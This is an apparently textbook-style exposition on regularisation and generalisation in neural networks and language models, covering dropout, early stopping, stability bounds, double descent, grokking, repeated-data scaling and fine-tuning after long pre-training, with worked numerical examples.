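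The gains from dropout are less certain when developers train an existing model further on a small specialised dataset. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three models on a mixture of general text and 20 million tokens of mathematics, repeated about 90 times for the smallest model. Ordinary dropout delayed the collapse of that model's mathematical performance. But its best average score in mathematics rose only slightly, from 44.5 to 45.0, and its score on general tasks fell from 52.8 to 51.4. When they used code instead of mathematics, dropout improved programming but cut a measure of instruction following from 42.4 to 13.5. These comparisons use each method's best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), so they exclude the later collapse of the model without dropout and make the benefit of dropout look smaller.

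Wang and colleagues got better mathematics results by hiding predictable input tokens instead of switching off neurons. In their experiments, a lower validation loss did not always mean higher accuracy. Raising the maximum share of hidden tokens from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the best validation loss from 0.689 to 0.670, but average accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 44.9% to 42.7%.

Xue and colleagues list GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA, Chinchilla and Gopher among the large models trained without dropout. In 2025, Liu, Bauer and Manning still described omitting dropout as the trend for large language models. Galactica, a model with 120 billion weights, was an exception. Its developers used dropout and trained for about four epochs on 106 billion tokens without seeing overfitting. Xue and colleagues suggest that dropout may have been the reason, but nobody trained a version without it for comparison.

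Dropout remains more common in fine-tuning than in pre-training, because fine-tuned models often see a small data set several times. Liu, Bauer and Manning used it when fine-tuning their BERT models for two or three epochs, including the ones they had pre-trained without it. Other forms of regularisation also become more useful when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay for language models trained repeatedly on a fixed amount of text was 30 times the usual value.

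## Early stopping and the length of training

Early stopping ends training before the loss reaches its minimum but, unlike dropout, does not change the loss being minimised. It leaves the training loss higher than further training would, so when it improves test performance, the improvement cannot come from a better fit to the training data.

### The procedure

The usual method needs a validation set and a number called the patience.

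1. After each epoch, measure the loss or error rate on the validation set, and save the weights if the score is the best so far.
2. Stop when the score has not improved for as many epochs as the patience allows.
3. Restore the saved weights.

Suppose the validation error over seven epochs is 20%, 15%, 13%, 12%, 12.5%, 12.2% and 12.6%. With a patience of three, training stops after the seventh epoch and returns the weights from the fourth. Patience is needed because validation error fluctuates, and stopping at the first rise would often end training too soon.

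The 12% probably underestimates the final network's error, because choosing the best epoch is like choosing the best of several candidate networks. An unbiased score still requires a separate test set. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet without regularisers, the best checkpoint reached 63.16% test accuracy and the last one 59.80%, but they picked the best one by its test accuracy.

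### Linear regression

In linear regression one can work out exactly what early stopping leaves unlearned. Take the loss L(w) = ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n), and let ŵ be the weights that minimise it. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ, the gradient is λ times the remaining distance to ŵ, so each step of size η multiplies that distance by 1 − ηλ. Starting from zero, t steps cover the fraction

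1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

of the way to ŵ. With η = 0.1 and t = 20, this is about 88% in a direction of curvature 1 and 2% in a direction of curvature 0.01.

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, has an effect similar to early stopping. It adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖w‖² and covers the fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the distance from zero to the unpenalised solution in each direction. The natural choice of μ to match t steps of gradient descent is 1/(ηt), which is 0.5 here.

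| Curvature λ | Early stopping, 20 steps | Ridge regression, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

With small steps, early stopping covers between 1 and 1.3 times as much of the distance as the matching ridge solution, whatever the curvature.

Leaving weak directions unfitted helps when they contain mostly noise. Suppose the labels have noise of variance σ² and new inputs have the same covariance as the training inputs. If the true weight in some direction is w\*, and training covers the fraction s, that direction adds

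(1 − s)²λw\*² + s²σ²/n

to the expected squared test error, measured against noiseless answers. Fitting a direction completely costs σ²/n however weak it is, and ignoring it costs λw\*². Ignoring it is therefore better when λw\*² is below σ²/n.

In this example, n = 100, σ² = 1 and η = 0.1. One direction has curvature 1 and true weight 1, and 50 directions have curvature 0.01. The table compares two possible values for the true weights in those 50 directions.

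| Steps | Test error, weak true weights 0.1 | Test error, weak true weights 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 | 5.50 |
| 20 | 0.027 | 4.35 |
| 50 | 0.016 | 4.08 |
| 200 | 0.030 | 3.04 |
| 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| No limit | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Stopping at step 50 divides the test error by about 33 in the first case and multiplies it by 8 in the second. Both cases have the same Hessian, so the curvature of the loss landscape does not determine when to stop.

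Yao and colleagues (2007) helped develop the general theory of early stopping. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) cites them for the result that early-stopped gradient descent can approach the best possible error as data grows, even where interpolating the noise would do harm. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) studied kernel regression, which is linear regression on transformed inputs. It derived a stopping rule that needs no validation data and proved that the rule achieves the best possible rates for several classes of smooth functions. In simulations, the rule compared favourably with one based on held-out data.

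### Logistic regression

Wu and colleagues proved a stronger result for classification, where training to convergence can be much worse than stopping early. They assumed normally distributed inputs and labels of +1 or −1 drawn from a logistic model with true weights w\*. Some labels are wrong by chance, so no boundary separates the two classes in the whole population. But when the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, some boundary separates those examples perfectly. Gradient descent then approaches the boundary with the largest margin while the weights grow without limit.

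As the weights grow, the classifier becomes more confident, including about examples it gets wrong. If a classifier's outputs on new examples all have size γ and 10% of its predictions are wrong, its expected logistic loss is lowest, at 0.33, when γ is about 2.2. The loss rises to 2 at γ = 20 and to 10 at γ = 100, although the error rate is still 10%. Wu and colleagues proved that the test loss of gradient descent run to convergence is infinite in this setting, and that its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a constant amount. With a well-chosen stopping time, both the test loss and the error rate approach the best possible values as the number of examples grows. Because the loss can rise while the error rate stays the same, a stopping rule that monitors validation loss may stop training long before one that monitors validation error.

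The proof of the positive result stops training when the training loss falls to that of the true weights, or of a simplified version of them. The true weights do not fit the wrong labels, so any lower training loss must come partly from fitting noise. For any comparison weights u, gradient descent with small enough steps satisfies

‖wₜ − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(wₜ) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

While the training loss is at least L(u), the distance from wₜ to u is therefore at most ‖u‖. So when the loss reaches L(u), the norm of the weights is at most 2‖u‖, apart from the effect of the last step. This bound on the norm then limits the generalisation gap.

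Early stopping can find a better decision boundary as well as smaller weights. For one family of problems with few relevant inputs, Wu and colleagues proved that every classifier that fits all n training labels has an excess error (its error rate minus the minimum possible) of at least order 1/√(ln n). This bound shrinks so slowly that halving its value at 1,000 examples takes 10¹² examples. With early stopping, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially as the target excess error shrinks.

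The stopping time in the theorem depends on the unknown true weights, so it cannot be used as a practical rule. The theorem also does not show that early stopping is better than weight decay. The same paper shows that, for any smooth convex loss, the early-stopped weights and the matching ridge-style solution point in directions at most 45 degrees apart and differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415.

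### Wrong labels in neural networks

Arpit and colleagues found that networks tend to learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved this for a network with one hidden layer, on data that falls into tight clusters, each with a single true label.

The matrix H from the earlier convergence proofs shows why. Suppose ten inputs of length 1 come from one cluster, with a dot product of 0.99 between every pair, and eight have the correct label +1 while two have the wrong label −1. For a very wide ReLU network, H has one eigenvalue of 4.75, for the pattern in which all ten predictions move together, and nine eigenvalues of 0.027, for patterns that separate the predictions.

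With η = 0.1 and small starting weights, 20 training steps fit the average label of 0.6 almost completely but only about 5% of the differences between labels. The network then predicts about 0.62 for the eight correctly labelled inputs and 0.51 for the two mislabelled inputs, so it classifies all ten correctly. The predictions for the two mislabelled inputs turn negative, and so match the sign of their wrong labels, only at about step 172.

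The weights must also move farther to fit the wrong labels. The formula √(yᵀH⁻¹y) gives a distance of about 1.5 for ten matching labels and 15.3 for these. Li and colleagues proved similarly that a network's weights must move a distance of order 1/ε for it to give different labels to two inputs that are ε apart.

Their main theorem guarantees that, after O(K) steps, the network correctly classifies every input close to a cluster centre, including new ones. The required width depends on the number of clusters and how distinct they are, not on the number of examples. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. The permitted share falls as the number of classes grows, to about 3% for ten evenly spaced labels.

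In practice, early stopping tolerated much more noise. Li and colleagues trained a network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST images, some with corrupted labels, and used 10,000 more for validation and another 10,000 for testing. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted the corrupted labels almost perfectly and did worse on test images. When they stopped training early, test accuracy stayed high. Even with half of the training labels corrupted, the network stopped early predicted nearly all the true labels of the training images.

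These guarantees depend on the data having clusters with consistent labels. As a partial check, the researchers measured how a network's predictions on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars responded to changes in its weights. Only 10 to 20 directions had more than a tenth of the strongest response, both before and after training, which fits the assumption that a few patterns dominate early learning. If the true labels varied mostly along the weak directions, early stopping would discard that variation along with the noise.

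### Stability bounds

Other theoretical work bounds the generalisation gap using the number and size of the training steps. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) asked how much a single training example can affect the result of SGD.

Let A(S) be the weights that a training procedure A produces from a data set S. The procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two data sets S and S′ of the same size that differ in one example, and for any example z,

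E[ℓ(A(S); z) − ℓ(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

where ℓ is the loss and the average is over the random choices made in training.

If a procedure is ε-uniformly stable, its expected generalisation gap is at most ε. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and retrain, the network has not seen the original example, so the loss on it is a test loss. Stability ensures that the swap changes this loss by at most ε on average, so the training loss on each example is, on average, within ε of a test loss.

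For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues gave a short proof of a bound on ε. They assumed that each example's gradient has length at most G and changes by at most β per unit of distance in parameter space, and that every step size ηₜ is at most 2/β.

1. Run SGD on S and S′ from the same starting weights, drawing one example per step and using the same random choices for both.
2. With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that S and S′ share. For a convex loss and steps of this size, such a step never increases the distance between the two sets of weights.
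3. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each set of weights then moves by at most ηₜG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηₜG.
4. The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηₜG/n per step. A distance of d changes the loss on any example by at most Gd.

Adding up T steps gives

generalisation gap ≤ (2G²/n) Σ ηₜ.

For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, G is 1. At a constant step size of 0.01, the bound grows by 0.02 per epoch, reaching 0.2 after ten epochs and 2 after a hundred. If the loss is strongly convex, as it is with weight decay, the steps on shared examples bring the two sets of weights closer together. The bound then stays of order 1/n however long training continues.

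This analysis of optimisation does have consequences for test performance. With random labels of +1 and −1, no classifier can have an expected test loss below ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap between training and test loss after ten epochs is at most 0.2, so the expected training loss must be at least 0.49. A training loss far below that after ten epochs is therefore evidence that the labels contain a pattern. The argument from random labels does not apply here, because it requires a training procedure that fits both real and random labels.

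The bound also makes the trade-off in early stopping explicit. Continuing to train lowers the optimisation error but raises the bound on the gap. Suppose that G is 1, n is 50,000, the step size is 0.01 and training starts at a distance of 5 from a minimum. For the average of the weights over training, Hardt and colleagues give bounds that limit the expected test loss to the lowest training loss plus

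0.025/E + 0.01E + 0.005

after E epochs. The sum is 0.040 after one epoch, 0.038 after two and 0.108 after ten.

Non-convex losses are harder, because a step on a shared example can push the two sets of weights apart, multiplying their distance by up to 1 + ηₜβ. The proof uses the fact that SGD usually takes many steps before it first meets the example that differs, and until then the two runs are identical. If the step size also shrinks as c/t, the steps are already small by the time the runs separate. The resulting bound is of order

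T^(1 − 1/(βc + 1))/n.

With βc = 1, the bound is √T/n, or 0.014 after ten epochs on 50,000 examples, ignoring constants. With βc = 9, it is 2.7 and gives no guarantee. Practical schedules rarely shrink the step size so quickly, and with a constant step size this argument gives a bound that grows exponentially.

In experiments on images and text, Hardt and colleagues trained pairs of networks on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between their weights grew less than linearly even where the theory allowed exponential growth, so the bounds are pessimistic. Halving the step size typically halved the generalisation gap at a given epoch. Slower learning may explain part of this reduction, because a network that has fitted less of its training data usually has a smaller gap.

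### Labels and uniform stability

Hardt and colleagues wrote that "fast training time by itself is sufficient to prevent overfitting". Zhang and colleagues objected in 2016 that uniform stability depends only on the training procedure, not on the labels. Uniform stability covers every possible data set, including the random labels on which their small Inception network had a gap of 90 percentage points. For a run long enough to fit those labels, which need not be much longer than usual, ε must therefore be at least 0.9, even when the network is trained on true labels.

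Uniform stability is not necessary for good generalisation. Full-batch gradient descent uses every example from the first step, so two runs on datasets that differ in one example separate immediately. Hardt and colleagues noted that the method is not uniformly stable for non-convex losses, but Geiping and colleagues trained full-batch networks that performed as well as those trained with SGD. Hoffer and colleagues found that large-batch training needed more steps to generalise well, which is almost the reverse of the advice to train faster.

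Later researchers replaced the worst case with quantities that depend on the data. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) derived bounds based on the loss and curvature at the starting weights. These bounds help compare starting points, for instance when fine-tuning a model, but a network with random weights has about the same loss on true and random labels.

A more direct remedy is to measure the gradients along the actual path instead of assuming they have the maximum length G. For squared loss, gradients shrink in proportion to the errors. When the network fits the labels quickly, a single example therefore has little further influence on the weights, while random labels keep the gradients large for longer. Richards and Kuzborskij (2021) applied stability to networks with one hidden layer without relying on the neural tangent kernel. Hardt and colleagues had left open whether momentum, which adds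 part of the previous step to each new one, makes SGD less stable. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) argues that SGD with momentum is stable.

### Epoch-wise double descent

Stopping when validation error starts to rise is a mistake if the error would later fall below its first minimum. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) observed this second fall in large networks. They trained ResNet-18s of different widths on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the training labels wrong.

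| Size of network | Test error during training |
|---|---|
| Too small to fit the training data | Falls throughout |
| Barely able to fit it | Falls, then rises |
| Large | Falls, rises, then falls again |

In some runs with 10% wrong labels, the error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum. Wrong labels made the peak in error higher.

Nakkiran and colleagues related the peak in test error to effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no errors. Training for longer raises this complexity. They conjectured that raising it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the size of the training set, but may increase test error when the two are similar. If so, early stopping would help only networks that can barely fit their data. They acknowledged that the conjecture is imprecise, because they had no principled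 way to define "almost no errors" or to predict how wide the range is in which more complexity may increase test error.

Linear regression can produce the same curve when it learns different directions at different speeds. Suppose σ²/n is 0.01 and η is 0.1. Suppose also that 100 directions have curvature 1 and λw\*² = 0.01, and one direction has curvature 0.001 and λw\*² = 1. By the earlier formula, test error falls from 2.0 to 1.5 at step 7 as the model learns the signal in the fast directions. It rises to 1.98 by step 50 as the model fits their noise, then falls to 1.01 by step 50,000, once the model has learned the slow direction. The error does not drop below 1.5 again until about step 3,500, so an early-stopping rule that ends training before then would keep the weights from step 7.

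In deep networks the causes are less clear. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) attributes the double descent caused by wrong labels to two stages. First the hidden layers' features get worse, and later the wrong labels dominate the output layer's updates. Throughout, a simple classifier fitted to the hidden layers predicted the true labels better than the network itself. Removing the wrong labels eliminated both the double descent and these effects.

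Wrong labels may not be the only cause of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) describes networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes. Test loss showed a double descent when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were balanced. The unbalanced set also had 7 million events, compared with 800,000 in the balanced set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

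### Grokking

Grokking is an even more extreme delay, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered it in small transformers trained on tables of arithmetic. Their main example was division modulo 97, where answers wrap around to stay between 0 and 96. The network saw half of the 9,312 possible equations, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol, and had to complete the rest.

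Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but the network showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and its validation accuracy did not approach 100% until nearly a million steps. The validation loss rose and then fell again. An early-stopping rule with a patience of 10,000 steps would have returned a network hardly better than guessing.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. In a task that combined rearrangements of five objects, when the training set contained about 25% to 30% of the possible equations, removing one percentage point of them increased the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the median time five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalised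 within the time allowed, even with 95% of the equations. A network that has just memorised its training set can therefore look the same whether or not further training will help.

Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to training they tried. The earlier two-weight model shows how weight decay can produce a delay. In this example, the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the model starts from weights (5, 0) and trains on the single example x = (1, 1), y = 1, with η = 0.25 and a penalty of 0.0005‖w‖².

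Within ten steps, gradient descent gets close to (3, −2), where the training loss is below 0.00001 but the test error is about 12.4. The training loss is constant along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, so only the penalty moves the weights along it, shortening the remaining distance by 0.025% per step. The test error is 7.6 after 1,000 steps and falls below 0.01 after about 14,000. Doubling the penalty roughly halves the delay, and without a penalty the test error never improves. If the true weights had been (3, −2), the same run would have had almost no test error after ten steps, and the error would then have risen steadily.

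Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that this kind of delay occurs in linear regression with weight decay and many weights. They derived bounds on its length and showed that changing the training settings can lengthen or eliminate it. The bounds also described how non-linear networks behaved in experiments.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in the million-step run. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without it. In that model, the delay depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal, any regularisation and the ratio of examples to input dimensions. Even after the model has learned the useful feature, irrelevant inputs can still influence it enough to keep test accuracy low.

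Other accounts describe what changes inside the network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) cites evidence that networks trained on modular arithmetic begin to generalise when they develop a representation based on waves of different frequencies. It also cites an experiment in which amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient made grokking more than 50 times faster. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes a competition between a large group of neurons that memorises and a smaller one that generalises. It also covers an account in which the network shifts from behaving almost like a linear model to learning new features. Discouraging flat solutions can also delay generalisation, as in experiments by Han and colleagues. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms* concludes that nobody has yet combined these findings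 into a single explanation.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data* reports it on images, language and molecules, though the effect was sometimes less dramatic. The researchers had to induce it, so their results show that delayed generalisation can occur on natural data, but not that it is common in ordinary training.

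## Language models that see most of their data once

Large language models learn to predict the next token, and most of them see nearly all of their training text only once. Training loss and test loss are then nearly the same, so faster optimisation directly improves predictions on new text. Training loss and test performance diverge when the training text repeats, or when people use the model for a task other than predicting similar text.

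### Training on fresh examples

Let θₜ be the weights just before step t, and zₜ the example that SGD uses at that step. If zₜ is new, the weights depend only on earlier examples, so

E[ℓ(θₜ; zₜ) | θₜ] = expected loss at θₜ.

When an example is new to the model, its loss before the update is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. Its gradient is likewise an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. SGD on fresh data therefore moves downhill on the expected loss, and a faster optimiser reaches a lower test loss with the same amount of data.

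The earlier two-weight model with true weights (1, 0) shows the difference. Suppose every training example is new, with independent standard normal inputs and no label noise. Each SGD step on the loss ½(error)² then multiplies the expected squared test error by 1 − 2η + 4η². Starting from (0, 0), where the test error is 1, ten steps reduce it to 0.06 with a learning rate of η = 0.25 but only to 0.39 with η = 0.05. If the model instead trains repeatedly on the single example (1, 1), the test error converges to 0.5 with either learning rate, and the higher one only makes it converge sooner.

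The argument has three conditions:

- **No repetition.** On a second pass, the weights already depend on the example.
- **No duplicates.** A copy of an earlier document counts as a repetition. If 5% of documents are copies and the model's loss on them is lower by 1, the average training loss is 0.05 too low, which is more than some of the differences between optimisers reported below.
- **The same distribution.** The test text must come from the same mixture of sources as the training text at that point in the run.

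These conditions remove the generalisation gap but do not ensure a low loss. Which question remains open depends on the setting.

| Setting | Relation of training loss to the goal | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh text, tested on similar text | Estimates test loss | Speed: what makes the loss fall faster? |
| Repeated text | Lower than test loss | Overfitting: how much can a model learn from limited text? |
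| A different task | Measures something else | Transfer: which models with equal loss do best? |

### Comparing limited data with endless data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, asked whether single-pass training can also explain how networks generalise from limited data. They split test error differently from the usual sum of training error and generalisation gap:

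test error = test error with fresh data + bootstrap error.

The first term is the test error of an identical network trained for the same number of steps, with new examples at every step. The bootstrap error is the remaining difference. If it is small, explaining generalisation reduces to explaining how quickly networks learn from fresh data.

CIFAR-10 has too few images for this comparison, so the researchers generated 6 million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with an accurate classifier. They also used real ImageNet photographs of hunting dogs and birds, though with these they could only approximate endless data.

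| Task | Limited data | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic CIFAR-10 images | 50,000 images, 100 epochs | 5 million images, one pass |
| Dogs and birds | 10,000 images, 120 epochs | 155,000 images, fewer than 8 epochs, with random augmentation |

They stopped both runs once the network with limited data reached 1% training error, because after that point that network hardly changes while the other one keeps improving. They also measured soft error, which is 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label.

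Using soft error matters when labels are uncertain. Suppose 80% of images of a certain kind have the label "cat" and 20% "dog". A network trained on endless data learns to give "cat" a probability of 0.8, so it always answers "cat" and is wrong 20% of the time. A network that has fitted every label in a small sample may answer "cat" for only about 80% of such images, which makes it wrong 32% of the time, but both networks have a soft error of 32%.

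By this measure, the two kinds of training gave similar results on the synthetic images for a range of standard architectures and learning rates. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million weights, the two soft errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other.

In one comparison, a convolutional network and a fully connected one both fitted nearly all of the 50,000 training images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned faster when trained on fresh data, and its test performance was almost the same as when it trained on the 50,000 images. Implicit bias is the usual explanation for such a difference, but Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that explaining why the convolutional network lowers the expected loss faster may be enough. That explanation would still depend on facts about images, since convolution would give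 no such advantage on data without spatial structure.

More training data reduced the bootstrap error, but it mainly delayed the point at which the network had fitted all of it, which prolonged useful training. Data augmentation had a similar effect.

The bootstrap error was larger with small data sets and without augmentation, and it can be large even in linear regression, as in the two-weight example. The framework also fails when test error rises and falls during training, as in epoch-wise double descent. Test loss differed sharply between the two settings even where soft error did not, because a network that keeps training on the same images becomes increasingly confident. This limits what the result implies for language models, which researchers usually judge by their loss.

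### Repeated text

Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows about 3%. Developers may therefore have to repeat text more often.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition helps, with diminishing returns. They extended an existing formula for predicting a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, known as the Chinchilla scaling law. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, the extension replaces the number of tokens seen with a smaller, effective number. For U unique tokens and E epochs, this is

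D′ = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R\*)),

where R\* determines how quickly repeats lose their value. If R\* is 15, for example, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen are worth 10.5 times. Even endless repetition is worth at most 16 times.

In this formula, extra epochs can become useless but never harmful. However, when Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, the validation loss fell and then rose as the epochs continued. Larger models didn't solve the problem. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of epochs tuned for each size. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen such overfitting, but left out most of the affected runs when fitting their formula.

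With much stronger weight decay, the loss again fell steadily as models grew. The usual setting is 0.1, but the best values were 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two larger sizes. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the loss further.

| Method, with 200 million unique tokens | Validation loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|
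| Usual weight decay, best size and number of epochs | 3.75 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, 300 million weights | 3.57 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Ensemble of eight models, 300 million weights each | 3.32 | Measured |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual method would need about five times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure depends on extrapolating twice, but the best ensemble they actually trained was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. A single small model can also keep most of the gain. When Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-weight model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the eight-model ensemble, it reached a loss of 3.36.

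The models that worked best in a large ensemble were trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than the best single model, so each one overfitted more. Overfitting does less harm when the models overfit to different details, because averaging then cancels some of their errors. A model's generalisation gap is therefore a poor guide to its value in an ensemble.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) later added a separate overfitting penalty to the scaling formula, which grows with repetition. It draws on hundreds of models with up to a billion weights, trained for up to 16 epochs. Larger models overfitted faster, and a weight decay of 1.0 reduced overfitting by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports further gains from combining weight decay with hiding some of the input tokens. Dropout also helps mainly when text repeats.

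Among models trained on repeated text, those with lower validation loss usually do better on other tasks. Kim and colleagues chose their models by validation loss and ran standard question-answering benchmarks only afterwards. On these benchmarks, their best ensemble beat their best model with ordinary weight decay by over 9% on average. Small differences in loss are a less reliable guide to accuracy. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that all seven models trained on altered text had higher average accuracy than the baseline, but the one with the lowest loss was not the most accurate.

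### Equal loss and unequal transfer

Developers usually fine-tune a language model for tasks other than predicting web text, and two models with the same pre-training loss may differ in how well they adapt to those tasks.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, studied this with artificial text from known random processes. They could generate unlimited text, which ruled out overfitting, and could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in hidden tokens, then froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its internal representations to predict aspects of the grammatical structure of the same kind of text.

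| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose representation of a sentence is just the list of correct probabilities for the hidden token. No model can have a lower pre-training loss, yet the lookup table had the lowest accuracy on both tasks. Good predictions therefore do not guarantee representations useful for other purposes, even when the text comes from the same source.

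Transfer also improved when training continued after the loss had levelled off, and larger models transferred better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. In each case, the model that transferred better had a flatter minimum, measured by the trace of the Hessian. On a third task, for example, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model trained to transfer badly had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%.

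Liu and colleagues also explained why SGD might tend towards flat solutions in language models. Text is never fully predictable, so the gradients for individual examples remain noisy even at the lowest possible expected loss. When the model's probabilities are correct, the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the model's only weight is the log-odds of heads, the variance of the gradient and the curvature of the loss are both 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Reducing the noise therefore also reduces the Hessian's trace, and Liu and colleagues proved that SGD with a very small learning rate drifts towards flatter solutions among those with the lowest expected loss. By contrast, in the deep linear networks that Xu, Beneventano and colleagues studied, uneven label noise could push SGD towards sharper solutions.

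This role for flatness differs from the disputed link between sharpness and test error, because all the models predict new text equally well and there is no generalisation gap to explain. The experiments are limited evidence about cause. The second training method was designed to damage transfer, which could have raised sharpness as a side effect. The experiments used AdamW, whereas the theorem is about plain SGD, and models trained on real text are usually far from the lowest possible loss.

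### Longer pre-training and fine-tuning

A model with lower pre-training loss can even be worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, saved at different points in pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks.

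They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as pre-training continues. In smaller models trained from scratch, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights raised the loss more after longer pre-training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Eventually, the extra increase in loss outweighed the improvement from further pre-training.

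A linear network shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature of the data has strength 0.1 in the pre-training task and 0.5 in the fine-tuning task. If pre-training stops before the model learns the feature, fine-tuning leaves its strength at zero, because the two weights whose product sets that strength are both zero, so neither has a gradient. The squared error on the pre-training task is 0.1² = 0.01. If pre-training continues until the model learns the feature, fine-tuning can change its strength to 0.5, and the error rises to 0.4² = 0.16. In general, learning a feature during pre-training raises the pre-training loss measured after fine-tuning if fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength.

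Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in 7-billion-weight models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning can also reduce the damage, though the model sometimes learns the new task less well. Their results do not contradict those of Liu and colleagues, who continued training after the loss had stopped improving. Pre-training on web text rarely reaches that stage.

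Sharpness matters more directly here than in the debate about test error, because fine-tuning moves the weights, and the pre-training loss rises more when they move in directions of high curvature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the increase in sharpness to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate late in pre-training. But Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those with longer pre-training were still more sensitive, so the final learning rate cannot be the only cause. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes sharpness-aware minimisation or a higher peak learning rate during pre-training. In models with 60 million weights, both reduced curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took.

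Changing weight decay can also lower pre-training loss without improving performance after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models, where the models in each group differed only in the weight decay used for pre-training. Models with lower pre-training loss tended to do better on reasoning problems after fine-tuning, but three of the groups included exceptions.

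### Comparisons of optimisers

Faster optimisers are valuable when training data is fresh, and researchers have proposed many alternatives to AdamW. Muon is one of the best known. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, whereas Muon treats a layer's gradient as a matrix and makes its strength roughly equal in all directions. If the gradient has strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon moves the weights about equally far in both.

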